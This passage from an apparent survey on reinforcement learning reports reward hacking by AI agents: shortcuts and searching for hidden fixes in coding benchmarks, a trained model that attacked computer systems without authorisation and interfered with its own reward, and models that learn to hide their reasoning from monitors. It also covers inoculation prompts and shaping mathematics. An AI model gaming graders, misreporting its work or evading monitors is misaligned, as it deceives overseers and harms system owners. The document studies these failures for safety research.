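An obvious response to these curves is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximises the proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, where β sets the size of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that how well this works depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors.

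They treat the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The error has a *heavy tail* if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² (for t above 1). Take a policy that behaves like the old one, except that with probability 10/t it gives an answer whose error exceeds t. Such answers have an average error of 2t, so the proxy reward rises by about 20 points for any large t. When t is 1,000, one answer in 100 is of this kind, and the divergence is about 0.08. When t is one million, one answer in 100,000 is of this kind, and the divergence is about 0.00015. The penalty is then almost zero, but the proxy reward is still about 20 points higher. The true value has hardly changed, because nearly all the answers are as good or bad as before.

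A light-tailed error prevents this. If the error exceeds t with probability e^(−t), a policy needs a divergence of at least about 17 to gain 20 points from it. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit, is independent of the error, and both have light tails. They concede that independence probably fails in practice.

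The heavy-tail theorem establishes that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. The two reward models the researchers tested mostly appeared to have light tails. When they searched one of them for high-scoring text, the best result was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only 0.026. A bounded reward also rules out this failure, so it cannot happen with a verifier that returns 1 or 0, although such a verifier can still be wrong about half of what it accepts.

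### More samples from a faulty verifier

Suppose a language model answers a hard question correctly 5% of the time, and a verifier passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 500 are right, and all 500 pass. Of the 9,500 wrong answers, 475 also pass. An answer that passes therefore has a 51% chance (500/975) of being right.

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that something passes. With ten samples the chance is 64%, and with a hundred it is nearly 100%. But the accepted answer is right only 51% of the time, however many samples are drawn. On a harder question, which the language model gets right 1% of the time, this falls to 17%. Cutting the verifier's false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would raise the original 51% to 84%. Voting among the accepted answers may help if the right ones agree and the wrong ones are scattered, but this uses evidence that the verifier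 did not supply.

In theory, training with a divergence penalty has the same limit. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) start from the known result that the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and then rescales. All accepted answers have the same reward, so their proportions relative to one another don't change. As β approaches zero, the policy gives only accepted answers, and in the example 51% of them are right. On this account, the reward hacking comes from the starting policy, and training does not add to it.

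Actual training can depart from this because a neural network uses the same parameters for every question. Rewarding a wrong answer to one question can make it more likely on others, and not rewarding it there makes it less likely again. Li and colleagues studied this with a small network that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. The verifier accepted exactly one wrong answer per problem, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same one. At the start, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share averaged 16% at the end, although the ten runs varied widely and half finished below the starting level. With triple the learning rate, the share rose sharply in all ten.

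The verifier's error rate was the same in both cases, so it could not have predicted the outcome. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. This suggests that verifier repairs should start with the wrong answers that the language model already gives to many different questions. The evidence comes from a toy problem, and Li and colleagues only hypothesise that it explains why studies of larger models disagree.

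### Training against verifiers of known quality

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which every answer produced in training can be compared with the truth, which is impossible in most studies of reward hacking. A language model has to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that determined the decision. Only 124,416 different requests are possible, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true score is high when an explanation names those features and few others.

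The researchers trained a language model with 4 billion parameters for 150 steps, using either the exact verifier or a degraded one. Every run began from the same policy, which scored 0.731 on rule sets not used in training. The table shows one run for each of six verifiers.

| Verifier used in training | Score it reported late in training | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.932 | 0.838 |
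| Exact, but missing one access rule | 0.619 | 0.875 |
| Language model as judge | 1.000 | 0.865 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature with probability 15% | 0.515 | 0.678 |
| Checks only that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 1.000 | 0.667 |

Three verifiers reported a perfect score, but the true results ranged from a clear improvement to a clear loss. The last verifier had a loophole, because an explanation that names nearly every feature always names enough of them. The number of features the model named rose during training from 6.0 to 7.5 out of ten in this run, and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another. With the verifier that checked only the decision, every answer soon had the right decision and therefore the same score, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The verifier with a missing rule gave scores that were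 much too low, but it usually ranked two explanations correctly, which matters because this method learns from comparisons between answers.

Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend a test that needs no training. The designer writes pairs of good and bad answers and counts how often the verifier prefers the worse one, with ties counting as half. The rate was 0.504 for the decision-only verifier, about chance, and 0.208 for the one with the loophole. In their main experiments, a higher rate generally meant more damage, and verifiers that scored too generously did more damage than those that scored too harshly.

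The amount of damage is less certain. The loophole caused a loss of 0.218 points relative to exact training in the original experiments, but between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten runs on a second implementation. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. Every run showed a loss, though in three of the ten it was within the margin of error.

### Coding agents that take shortcuts

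Language models that run commands and edit files have many more ways to raise a score. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs on an isolated machine, such as repairing data files and speeding up programs. The models could do the jobs honestly or take shortcuts, such as using information meant for the grader or inventing the results of a skipped step. The final result was checked by a hidden recomputation and the logs were checked for shortcuts, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

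The shortcut rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero but then learned mainly from examples, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning is a cause, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Shortcuts also became much more common in jobs with five steps. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked against data the model could not see, so the model could no longer check that its work was right.

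Newer models have since replaced all 13. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested some of the replacements on 20 tasks from three large software projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM) that were not in the public benchmarks, after removing the official fixes from the test machine. Each of eight models attempted each task three times. Nearly all of them searched for the official fix on some tasks, often after an honest attempt had stalled. At least one model searched for it on every task except two very easy ones, one of which involved correcting an email address in a copyright notice. Gui separately tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, and it searched outside the project on only one task, where this was a reasonable way to investigate the fault.

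The study counts attempts, none of which could succeed because the answers were gone. The count partly depends on judgement, since looking through a machine's installed software can be either cheating or ordinary engineering. Gui argues that the models learned the habit in training environments where the answers were available. The behaviour fits that explanation, but the study did not compare models trained with and without such environments.

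Anthropic tested the effect of exploitable training environments more directly by training a large model on 80 of its own production environments that it knew were exploitable. It described the results in August 2026. The model learned to exploit the environments, and its misconduct extended well beyond them. In simulated tests it attacked computer systems without authorisation, including some that belonged to outsiders, and interfered with its own reward. It also gave dangerous advice when a grader would reward such advice. The version from before this training never made unauthorised attacks.

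But the trained model behaved well in tests that had no obvious grader or where misconduct would not raise the score. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. OpenAI calls this behaviour *reward-seeking*, meaning that a model represents what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. It reports that several leading models, in versions saved during training, reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. Such a model is hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests because many of them offer no reward for misbehaving.

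An earlier Anthropic experiment found broader effects. The model received hints about how to hack and, once it had learned to do so, also began to consider malicious goals and sabotage research, according to Anthropic's description, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The two experiments used different models and training, so it isn't clear why sabotage appeared in only one. Anthropic concludes from the later experiment only that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent security incidents involving AI agents. Comparing the model with its earlier version can't separate the effect of learning to hack from the effect of the reinforcement learning as a whole.

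### Whether more capable models hack more

Studies disagree about whether more capable models hack their rewards more. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects the main results. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, found that more capable models generally hack more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that models can pass only by cheating, gave the same result except for Claude models. SpecBench, which uses long coding projects, gave the opposite result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same tasks.

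Differences in task difficulty may explain part of this. A better model is more likely to find an honest solution if one exists, so it has less to gain from cheating, but on an impossible task its extra ability can only help it cheat. Thaman made tasks harder to solve honestly without changing the available shortcuts, and the shortcut rate rose for all 13 models. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, though a change as small as the latter could be chance. A ranking of models by hacking rate can therefore depend on how many of the tasks are too hard for each model.

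Training matters at least as much. The four most successful models in Thaman's benchmark had success rates between 86% and 89%, but their shortcut rates were 0%, 0%, 6.8% and 11.8%. Weak models may need some competence before they can hack a reward. When Arunkumar and colleagues gave a weak model better initial training, the damage from the loophole rose from 0.017 to 0.087. Gao and colleagues, however, found that a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. Their models could only write text for a fixed scorer, so they could not search a computer for answers.

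The rate can vary widely even for one model. According to Rogero, Cursor had a language model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a public benchmark, and the reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution. Gui's study found almost no cheating by Claude Opus 4.8, but the fixes were not there to find, and Gui counted it as honest work when a model recalled a fix from memory or came across one during routine browsing of a project's history. There is more agreement that more capable models use more sophisticated exploits, which matters for safety even if the rate stays constant.

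### Remedies and their limits

The best evidence is for making the verifier and its surroundings harder to exploit. Thaman did this by restricting access to files, protecting the grader and checking each step explicitly. The shortcut rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. But hardening removes opportunities to take shortcuts without removing the inclination, as the attempts in Gui's sealed environment show. Rogero notes that agents often try another route when one is closed. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtle exploits, so hardening has to continue for as long as models improve.

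A divergence penalty is easy to add, but it mainly limits how far training goes. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it acted like early stopping, because the true score at any given divergence was no better with the penalty than without it, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty also restrains useful learning, and it can fail when errors in the reward have heavy tails. *Correlated Proxies* suggests penalising changes in the states that a policy visits instead of changes in its actions, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a KL penalty on states can also fail when errors have heavy tails. Designers need a separate measure of the true objective to decide how strong to make the penalty.

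*Inoculation prompting* is meant to limit the wider effects of reward hacking without preventing the hacking itself. The training prompt states that exploiting the reward is acceptable in this setting, so a model that exploits it is following instructions. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives example wording, including "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". In the earlier Anthropic experiment that thezvi quotes, presenting hacking as acceptable stopped it from spreading to other misconduct, even though the model still learned to hack. Rogero cautions that researchers don't understand well why this works and have found gaps in it. The way the message is delivered also seems to matter. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good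 behaviour did not prevent the wider misalignment.

Telling a model not to hack is no more dependable. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model hacked in 80% of runs, both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat" added. The rate was 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer had intended.

The remaining option is to watch for hacking, often by having another model read the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of the shortcuts came with an explicit rationale, which usually presented the shortcut as efficient. A monitor that read only the reasoning would miss the other 28%. If developers also use the monitor's verdict as part of the reward, the monitor becomes another proxy, and Rogero reports that models can then learn to hide their reasoning while continuing to hack. Using the monitor only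 to find and repair faulty environments avoids that pressure, but developers still have to notice the problem. After assessing its own 2026 cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a security exercise with no permitted solution.

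## When the reward is correct but rarely received

A reward can match the true objective everywhere and still give a learner nothing to learn from. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 point for carrying a parcel to the end of a difficult corridor and 0 for everything else. Until the first delivery, every rollout scores 0, however close the robot came. Q-learning starts with all its estimates at zero, and each update leaves them at zero. Methods that adjust the policy directly favor actions that raised the return, but no action has raised it yet. The robot therefore keeps moving at random until it succeeds by luck.

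### The twenty-move corridor

The corridor has 20 squares, and on each one the robot chooses between two moves, one of which is correct. A correct move takes it one square forward, and a mistake sends it back to the start. A robot that chooses at random gets all 20 right about once in a million attempts.

Let E(n) be the average number of moves needed to make n correct moves in a row. The robot must first make n − 1 of them, which takes E(n − 1) moves, and then one more, which fails half the time and makes it start over. So E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + ½E(n), which gives E(n) = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2. For 20 squares this is 2,097,150 moves, or 24 days at one move a second, and each extra square roughly doubles the time.

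If a mistake moves the agent back only one step, the average falls to n(n + 1), or 420 moves, which take seven minutes. Both corridors have the same reward and require the same number of correct moves, so a designer can't use either to predict how hard exploration will be. The difficulty here depends on how much progress the agent loses with each mistake.

If Q-learning updates only the move just made and stores no old experience, the robot learns only about the last square from its first delivery. It must then reach that square again, still moving at random on the other 19, to learn anything about the second-to-last square. Learning the whole corridor this way takes about 4.2 million moves.

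### Groups of answers that all fail

Language models meet the same obstacle when a verifier returns 1 or 0. In a common training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the language model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, every score is zero and the question contributes nothing to learning. The same happens if all of them are right. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G answers contains both kinds, when each is right with probability p:

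1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups of 64 with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 47% |

Larger groups don't reduce the average number of answers the language model has to write for each correct one, although they look better in the table. At a success rate of 0.1%, that average is 1,000 answers, whatever the group size.

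In GRPO, a group of answers that all receive the same reward gives no training signal, and such unanimous groups are common in practice. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026), 69% of 800 logged groups of four answers gave no signal while a language model with 9 billion parameters trained on school mathematics. Many of these groups were probably all correct, since the questions were easy. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts but did learn from 1,000. Unanimous groups would explain this, although the paper does not report how many there were. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons, recommends logging the share of unanimous groups from the first step, because other measurements can look healthy after learning has stopped.

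*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much initial success training needs by rewarding language models only for producing a particular film quotation word for word. A model that already produced it 3.5% of the time reached 99.9%. Another went from 0.5% to 10%, and a third from 0.3% to 0.7%. The models differed in size, but size did not fully explain the results. Fine-tuning the second model on text that included the quotation raised its starting rate to 14%, and reinforcement learning then took it to 98.7%.

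A different scoring rule can let a language model learn from a group of answers that are all wrong. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* gives every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of the rest of the group, so when every answer fails, training makes all of them less likely. The model learns only what to avoid. That is enough in the corridor, where each square has only two moves, but an open-ended question has too many wrong answers for elimination alone to find the right one.

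### Bonuses for progress

The obvious remedy is to pay the robot for getting closer. Suppose that a mistake moves the robot one square back, and that the designer adds 0.1 points for each forward step but deducts nothing for a backward one. With γ = 0.99, a robot that walks straight to the end earns 1.82 points in bonuses and 0.83 for the delivery, about 2.6 in all. One that steps forward and back forever earns

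0.1 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 0.1/(1 − γ²),

which is 5.0 points. It can earn about 5.8 by walking to the last square first, collecting bonuses on the way, and pacing there. The best policy is now never to deliver. To make the robot deliver from the last square instead of pacing, the delivery reward would have to exceed about 4.9 points, or 49.9 at γ = 0.999.

In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on reward shaping). Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk in robot football, where rewards for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

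Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus that cannot change which policy is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), the designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state, and adds to each transition from s to s′ the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted bonuses are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

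In the sum, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last terms remain. A loop starts and ends in the same state, so without discounting its total is zero. With discounting, a loop can leave a small remainder, but the total over a whole run is −Φ(s₀) for every policy, provided that the potential is bounded and is zero wherever a run ends. Since every policy's return changes by the same amount, the ranking of policies stays the same.

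Suppose the potential in the corridor is 0.1 for each square advanced and zero after delivery. The first step forward then earns 0.099. The step back loses 0.1, which discounting reduces to 0.099, so pacing back and forth earns nothing and delivering is still worth 0.83.

The condition about endings is easy to miss. Suppose the software stops each run after 50 moves, each mistake moves the robot back one step, and the designer does not reset the potential at the cut-off. A robot that walks to square 18 and paces there until the run ends keeps 0.99⁵⁰ × 1.8, or 1.09 points, more than it would earn by delivering.

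Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The guarantee covers only which policies are best, not how quickly the robot will find them. According to Klassen, the ideal potential is the true value of each state. Every correct move in the corridor would then score 0 and every mistake below 0, so the robot could judge each move immediately. A designer who knew those values would already have solved the problem, but a rough substitute is often available, such as the negative of the distance to the goal. For a grid in which 80% of attempted moves succeed, the slides divide the distance by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps left.

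Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values include the potential. The bonus therefore has the same effect as a well-chosen first guess at the Q-values. This may partly explain why, as *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes, most successes in robotics have used simpler bonuses that aren't guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

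Language models can receive partial credit too. Clay and colleagues trained one on a single competition problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. It reached 10% when rewarded only for the final answer, and 92% when given credit for each of five intermediate steps. But they took those steps from a known solution, which nobody has for an unsolved problem. In the quotation task, the language model that had already seen the quotation did worse with partial credit for near matches than with the all-or-nothing reward, probably because near matches received almost as much reward as exact ones.

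### Rewarding novelty

A designer who cannot say what progress looks like can instead reward the robot for reaching unfamiliar situations. In the corridor, a robot that remembered which move had worked on each square, and always went back to the furthest square it knew, would guess wrong on about half the squares. Each wrong guess would waste one move and the walk back. The robot would make its first delivery after 125 moves on average, compared with 2.1 million if it moved at random.

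A *count-based* bonus encourages this behaviour by rewarding the robot less for a state each time it visits that state. Counting works for 20 squares but not for camera images, because the robot never sees exactly the same image twice. A *curiosity* bonus uses prediction error instead of a count. The robot trains an environment model as it goes and gets a larger bonus where that model predicts badly, on the theory that bad predictions indicate unfamiliar places.

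A bonus for prediction errors also rewards the robot for observations it can never learn to predict. Suppose a screen in the warehouse shows a new random digit every second, and the robot earns 0.01 points for each observation it fails to predict. The corridor becomes predictable after a few visits, but even the best guess about the next digit is always wrong 90% of the time. At γ = 0.99, watching the screen is worth 0.009 × 100 = 0.9 points, which is again more than delivering is worth. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*.

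One solution is to reward improvement in the robot's predictions instead of their error. The robot can't keep getting better at predicting random digits, so watching the screen soon earns no bonus, but small improvements are hard to measure when the error itself fluctuates. Another is to predict only what the robot's actions affect, but this fails if the robot can press the button that changes the digit. Reducing the bonus to zero as training proceeds helps with either method, since otherwise the final policy is still optimized for novelty as well as deliveries. None of this makes exploration safe, because a robot that seeks unfamiliar situations in a real warehouse may drive into the forklift lane.

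### Starting closer to success

A *curriculum* arranges tasks so that the learner succeeds at each stage. The designer could start the robot on the last square, where a random move delivers the parcel half the time, and then move the start back one square whenever the robot has mastered the rest, so that each stage adds only one unknown move. Resetting the robot is trivial in a simulator, but in a real warehouse somebody has to carry it back after every mistake.

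For language models, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) recommends choosing tasks that the model fails at the first attempt but solves within several, and choosing again as it improves. *DRIFT* (2026) suggests success rates between 20% and 80%, where at least 83% of groups of eight attempts give a signal. However, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that learning hard problems can make a model forget easier ones, so a curriculum should keep testing the model on problems it has already learned.

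Demonstrations are another way to get a first success. If the robot copies a person and chooses the correct move 90% of the time, it completes the corridor in 12% of attempts, and reinforcement learning can improve it from there. For mathematics, *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the language model the opening part of a reference solution and adjusts its length to keep the success rate near a target. The model can then learn from problems it could not solve from the beginning. Training has to remove this help before deployment so that the model also learns to start solutions itself.

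Demonstrations can also restrict what the learner tries later. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned language models on synthetic problems, using examples of forward reasoning, backward reasoning, or both. Reinforcement learning then improved each single-strategy model on problems that suited its strategy but hardly at all on the others, because it did not teach the missing strategy. Only the model that had seen both strategies became nearly perfect overall, as reinforcement learning taught it which one to use.

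### Does training add abilities or sharpen old ones?

That result is part of a wider dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a language model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If pass@k rises after training only for small k, the model has probably learned to produce solutions it could already find more often. If it also rises for large k, the model may have learned to solve problems it could not solve before.

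In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the *base models*, the versions before this training, overtook them as the number of attempts increased. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

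Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the share of problems it can solve within many attempts. For example, a base model that solves each of two problems 5% of the time will almost certainly solve both within 256 attempts at each. If training raises the success rate on one to 90% and lowers the other to 0%, average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

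To check whether the base model had guessed its correct answers, Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They also report that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though they tested this on only two problems. Training on a stronger language model's answers did raise pass@k throughout, so the measure can detect an expansion in what a model can solve.

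Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide some theory for this view in *The Coverage Principle*. They compare a language model with a reference policy that gives good answers, and measure how often the reference gives an answer that is at least N times as likely under the reference as under the model. Coverage is better when this happens less often. If the reference always gives the same answer, the model covers it at N = 256 only if it gives that answer with probability greater than 1/256. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for choosing the best of N answers to work. For methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

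Choosing among N answers leaves the language model unchanged, while training changes it after every batch, so later batches can contain answers that the first almost never would. The corridor is an extreme case. A policy that gets each move right half the time succeeds about once in a million attempts, while one that gets each move right 90% of the time succeeds once in eight, without using any new moves. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new abilities in this way, by improving sub-tasks that the language model can already solve until it can complete the whole chain. Until then, the learner still needs some reward for the improved parts, either from partial credit or from shorter tasks.

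*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can learn to solve new problems even while its pass@256 falls. During training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number of others were lost, so the total fell despite the gains. Some of these gains could be luck, because a problem with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 77% chance of being failed 256 times in a row. A second experiment supports them, however. Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts, with the penalty for wrong answers as the signal, raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of the method raised it from 53% to 63% on one competition, a difference of three problems out of 30.

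Studies with longer training or less familiar tasks give more evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained one base model for 1,000 steps with GRPO and, separately, with an objective that gives more weight to hard problems. The second version solved every problem that the base model and the GRPO version solved, plus three that neither did, so training length alone was not enough. In *AuXSpec* (2026), which concerns formal descriptions of what programs should do, a language model solved 33 problems within 256 attempts only after reinforcement learning, and one only before it. The gap narrowed as attempts increased, partly because the trained version had few problems left to solve. The paper also cites a 2025 report by Liu and colleagues that prolonged training expands the range of solvable problems most where the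 starting model is weak.

Results on tasks with many rounds of action suggest the same conclusion. *KARL* (2026) trained a language model to search for information, and on one benchmark its best result from two attempts exceeded the base model's best from sixteen. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, across three training algorithms and several base models, trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as attempts increased. However, sixteen attempts is a small number for this question, and the base model in *KARL* might have caught up with more.

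Other work from 2026 still supports the sharpening view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small language model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, reach the same conclusion because training hardly changed how well they could detect reasoning mistakes from the language model's internal activity. However, their model's pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which is some evidence against the claim that the base model already had all the knowledge.

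The experiment by Zhang and colleagues explains much of the disagreement, because they controlled all of the models' training data. They trained small language models on artificial problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning on problems of varying difficulty. On problems within the original range, pass@1 improved but pass@128 did not. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on those and on harder ones with up to 20. Reinforcement learning still needed some prior exposure to carry skills over to a new context. It failed when problems set in that context made up 0.1% or less of the original training data, but 1% was enough.

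These experiments used models with 100 million parameters and artificial problems, so the thresholds probably won't transfer to large models, but the pattern fits the other studies fairly well. Standard mathematics is familiar to most base models, and there training mainly makes existing solutions more reliable. Gains are wider where the base model is weak but sometimes succeeds. No study here shows a learner using a reward of 1 or 0 to learn something it never produced at any stage of training, possibly because, as in the corridor, it never receives the reward that would reinforce it.

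A loss of coverage matters more when the application allows more attempts. In the experiments by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, continuing from 5 to 20 passes through the training data raised accuracy on a single attempt from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. An assistant that gives one answer gains almost nothing from the extra training. A program that searches for proofs and can check hundreds of candidates does worse with it, so its training should stop after 5 passes.

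## Planning with a learned model that contains errors

A robot that needs millions of attempts to reach its first reward can make most of them in an environment model instead of the warehouse. If nobody can write down the rules, engineers can train a neural network on past records to predict the next state from the current state and action. Feeding each predicted state back into the network with the next action produces an imagined rollout. The network will be slightly wrong at every step, and these errors accumulate along the rollout. A planner that searches for the highest predicted return tends to pick plans whose predicted returns the errors inflate.

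### How small errors add up

One way to measure a one-step error is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the environment model's probability and the true probability for any set of next states. At the junction described earlier, the environment model's probability of a pallet in the right aisle was 0.3 and the true probability was 0.4, so the error was 0.1. Let δ be the largest such error over all states and actions.

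Suppose the same policy runs in the real warehouse and in the predicted one, with chance events matched as closely as possible. While the two runs are in the same state, they stay together for another step with probability at least 1 − δ, so they are still together after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. With δ = 0.01, that is 90% after 10 steps but only 37% after 100. Once they separate, nothing guarantees that they earn similar rewards. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the two expected returns can therefore differ by at most

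B = Σ γᵗ(1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ) = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ),

where h is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). This is the *simulation lemma*. Kearns and Singh published the original in 2002, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses this sharper form, which it credits to Lobel and Parr (2024).

For small errors, B is about h²δ, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the possible error. A longer rollout has more chances to go wrong, and each mistake affects more later rewards. At γ = 0.99, where the largest possible return is 100, a one-step error of 0.01 can make the predicted return wrong by up to 49.7, and an error of 0.0001 by up to 0.98. In the earlier loss bound, 2e + o, B limits how much a faulty environment model can contribute to e.

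The lemma gives an upper limit on error growth, and the actual growth varies with the model's design. *HaM-World* (2026) measured this growth on simulated control tasks. When its environment model predicted a finger spinning an object, the squared error rose from 0.72 after three steps to 2.53 after seven. The error of TD-MPC2, an established alternative, rose only from 3.48 to 3.61. The two programs' errors are measured in different learned coordinates, so the growth within each program is more informative than the gap between them. Errors can also take the form of contraction, in which repeated prediction brings different states closer together until they merge and a planner cannot distinguish a good plan from a bad one.

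### How a planner finds the errors

Suppose an environment model predicts the return of 999 of a robot's delivery routes to within 0.1 points. The thousandth route passes between two racks, and the records contain no attempt to drive between them. The model wrongly predicts that the robot fits, so it overrates this route by 3 points. The average error is at most about 0.1 points, and a test on 20 randomly chosen routes would miss the bad one 98% of the time. But a planner that compares all thousand routes will choose the bad one unless another route's predicted return is about 3 points higher than the bad route's true return. Choosing a plan because the model overrates it is called model exploitation, and a planner that compares more routes is more likely to do it.

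In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a neural network to plan for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube and move it to a target, using only camera images. The network learned to improve sequences of actions according to the outcomes that a fixed environment model predicted. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that this model predicted successful grasps even when the gripper had missed, with the cube attaching to the arm. Careless grasps therefore scored as well as careful ones, and no improvement in the search could have corrected this.

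### When the ranking reverses

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the problem in terms of rankings. Let J(p) be the expected return of policy p in the real world and J′(p) its expected return according to the environment model. The environment model is *exploitable*, for a given reward and set of policies, if the set contains policies p and q such that

J(p) > J(q) and J′(q) > J′(p).

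The junction is an example, because the error of 0.1 made the planner prefer the right aisle when the left was really better.

This definition has the same form as the definition of hackable rewards, and the main theorem matches the one Skalse and colleagues proved for rewards. If the set of policies contains an open set, so that the action probabilities can all shift slightly, an imperfect environment model is exploitable unless it ranks every policy correctly. As with rewards, the theorem excludes cases where all the policies have equal returns, and it still holds for nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies.

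The proof needed a new argument because returns depend linearly on rewards but not on transition probabilities. A change in how often an aisle is blocked alters how often the robot reaches every later state. The proof therefore uses small changes to the policy. If some change raises the real return and lowers the predicted one, the policies just before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists in the open set, the two returns rise and fall together there. Because each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends to all policies, so the rankings are identical.

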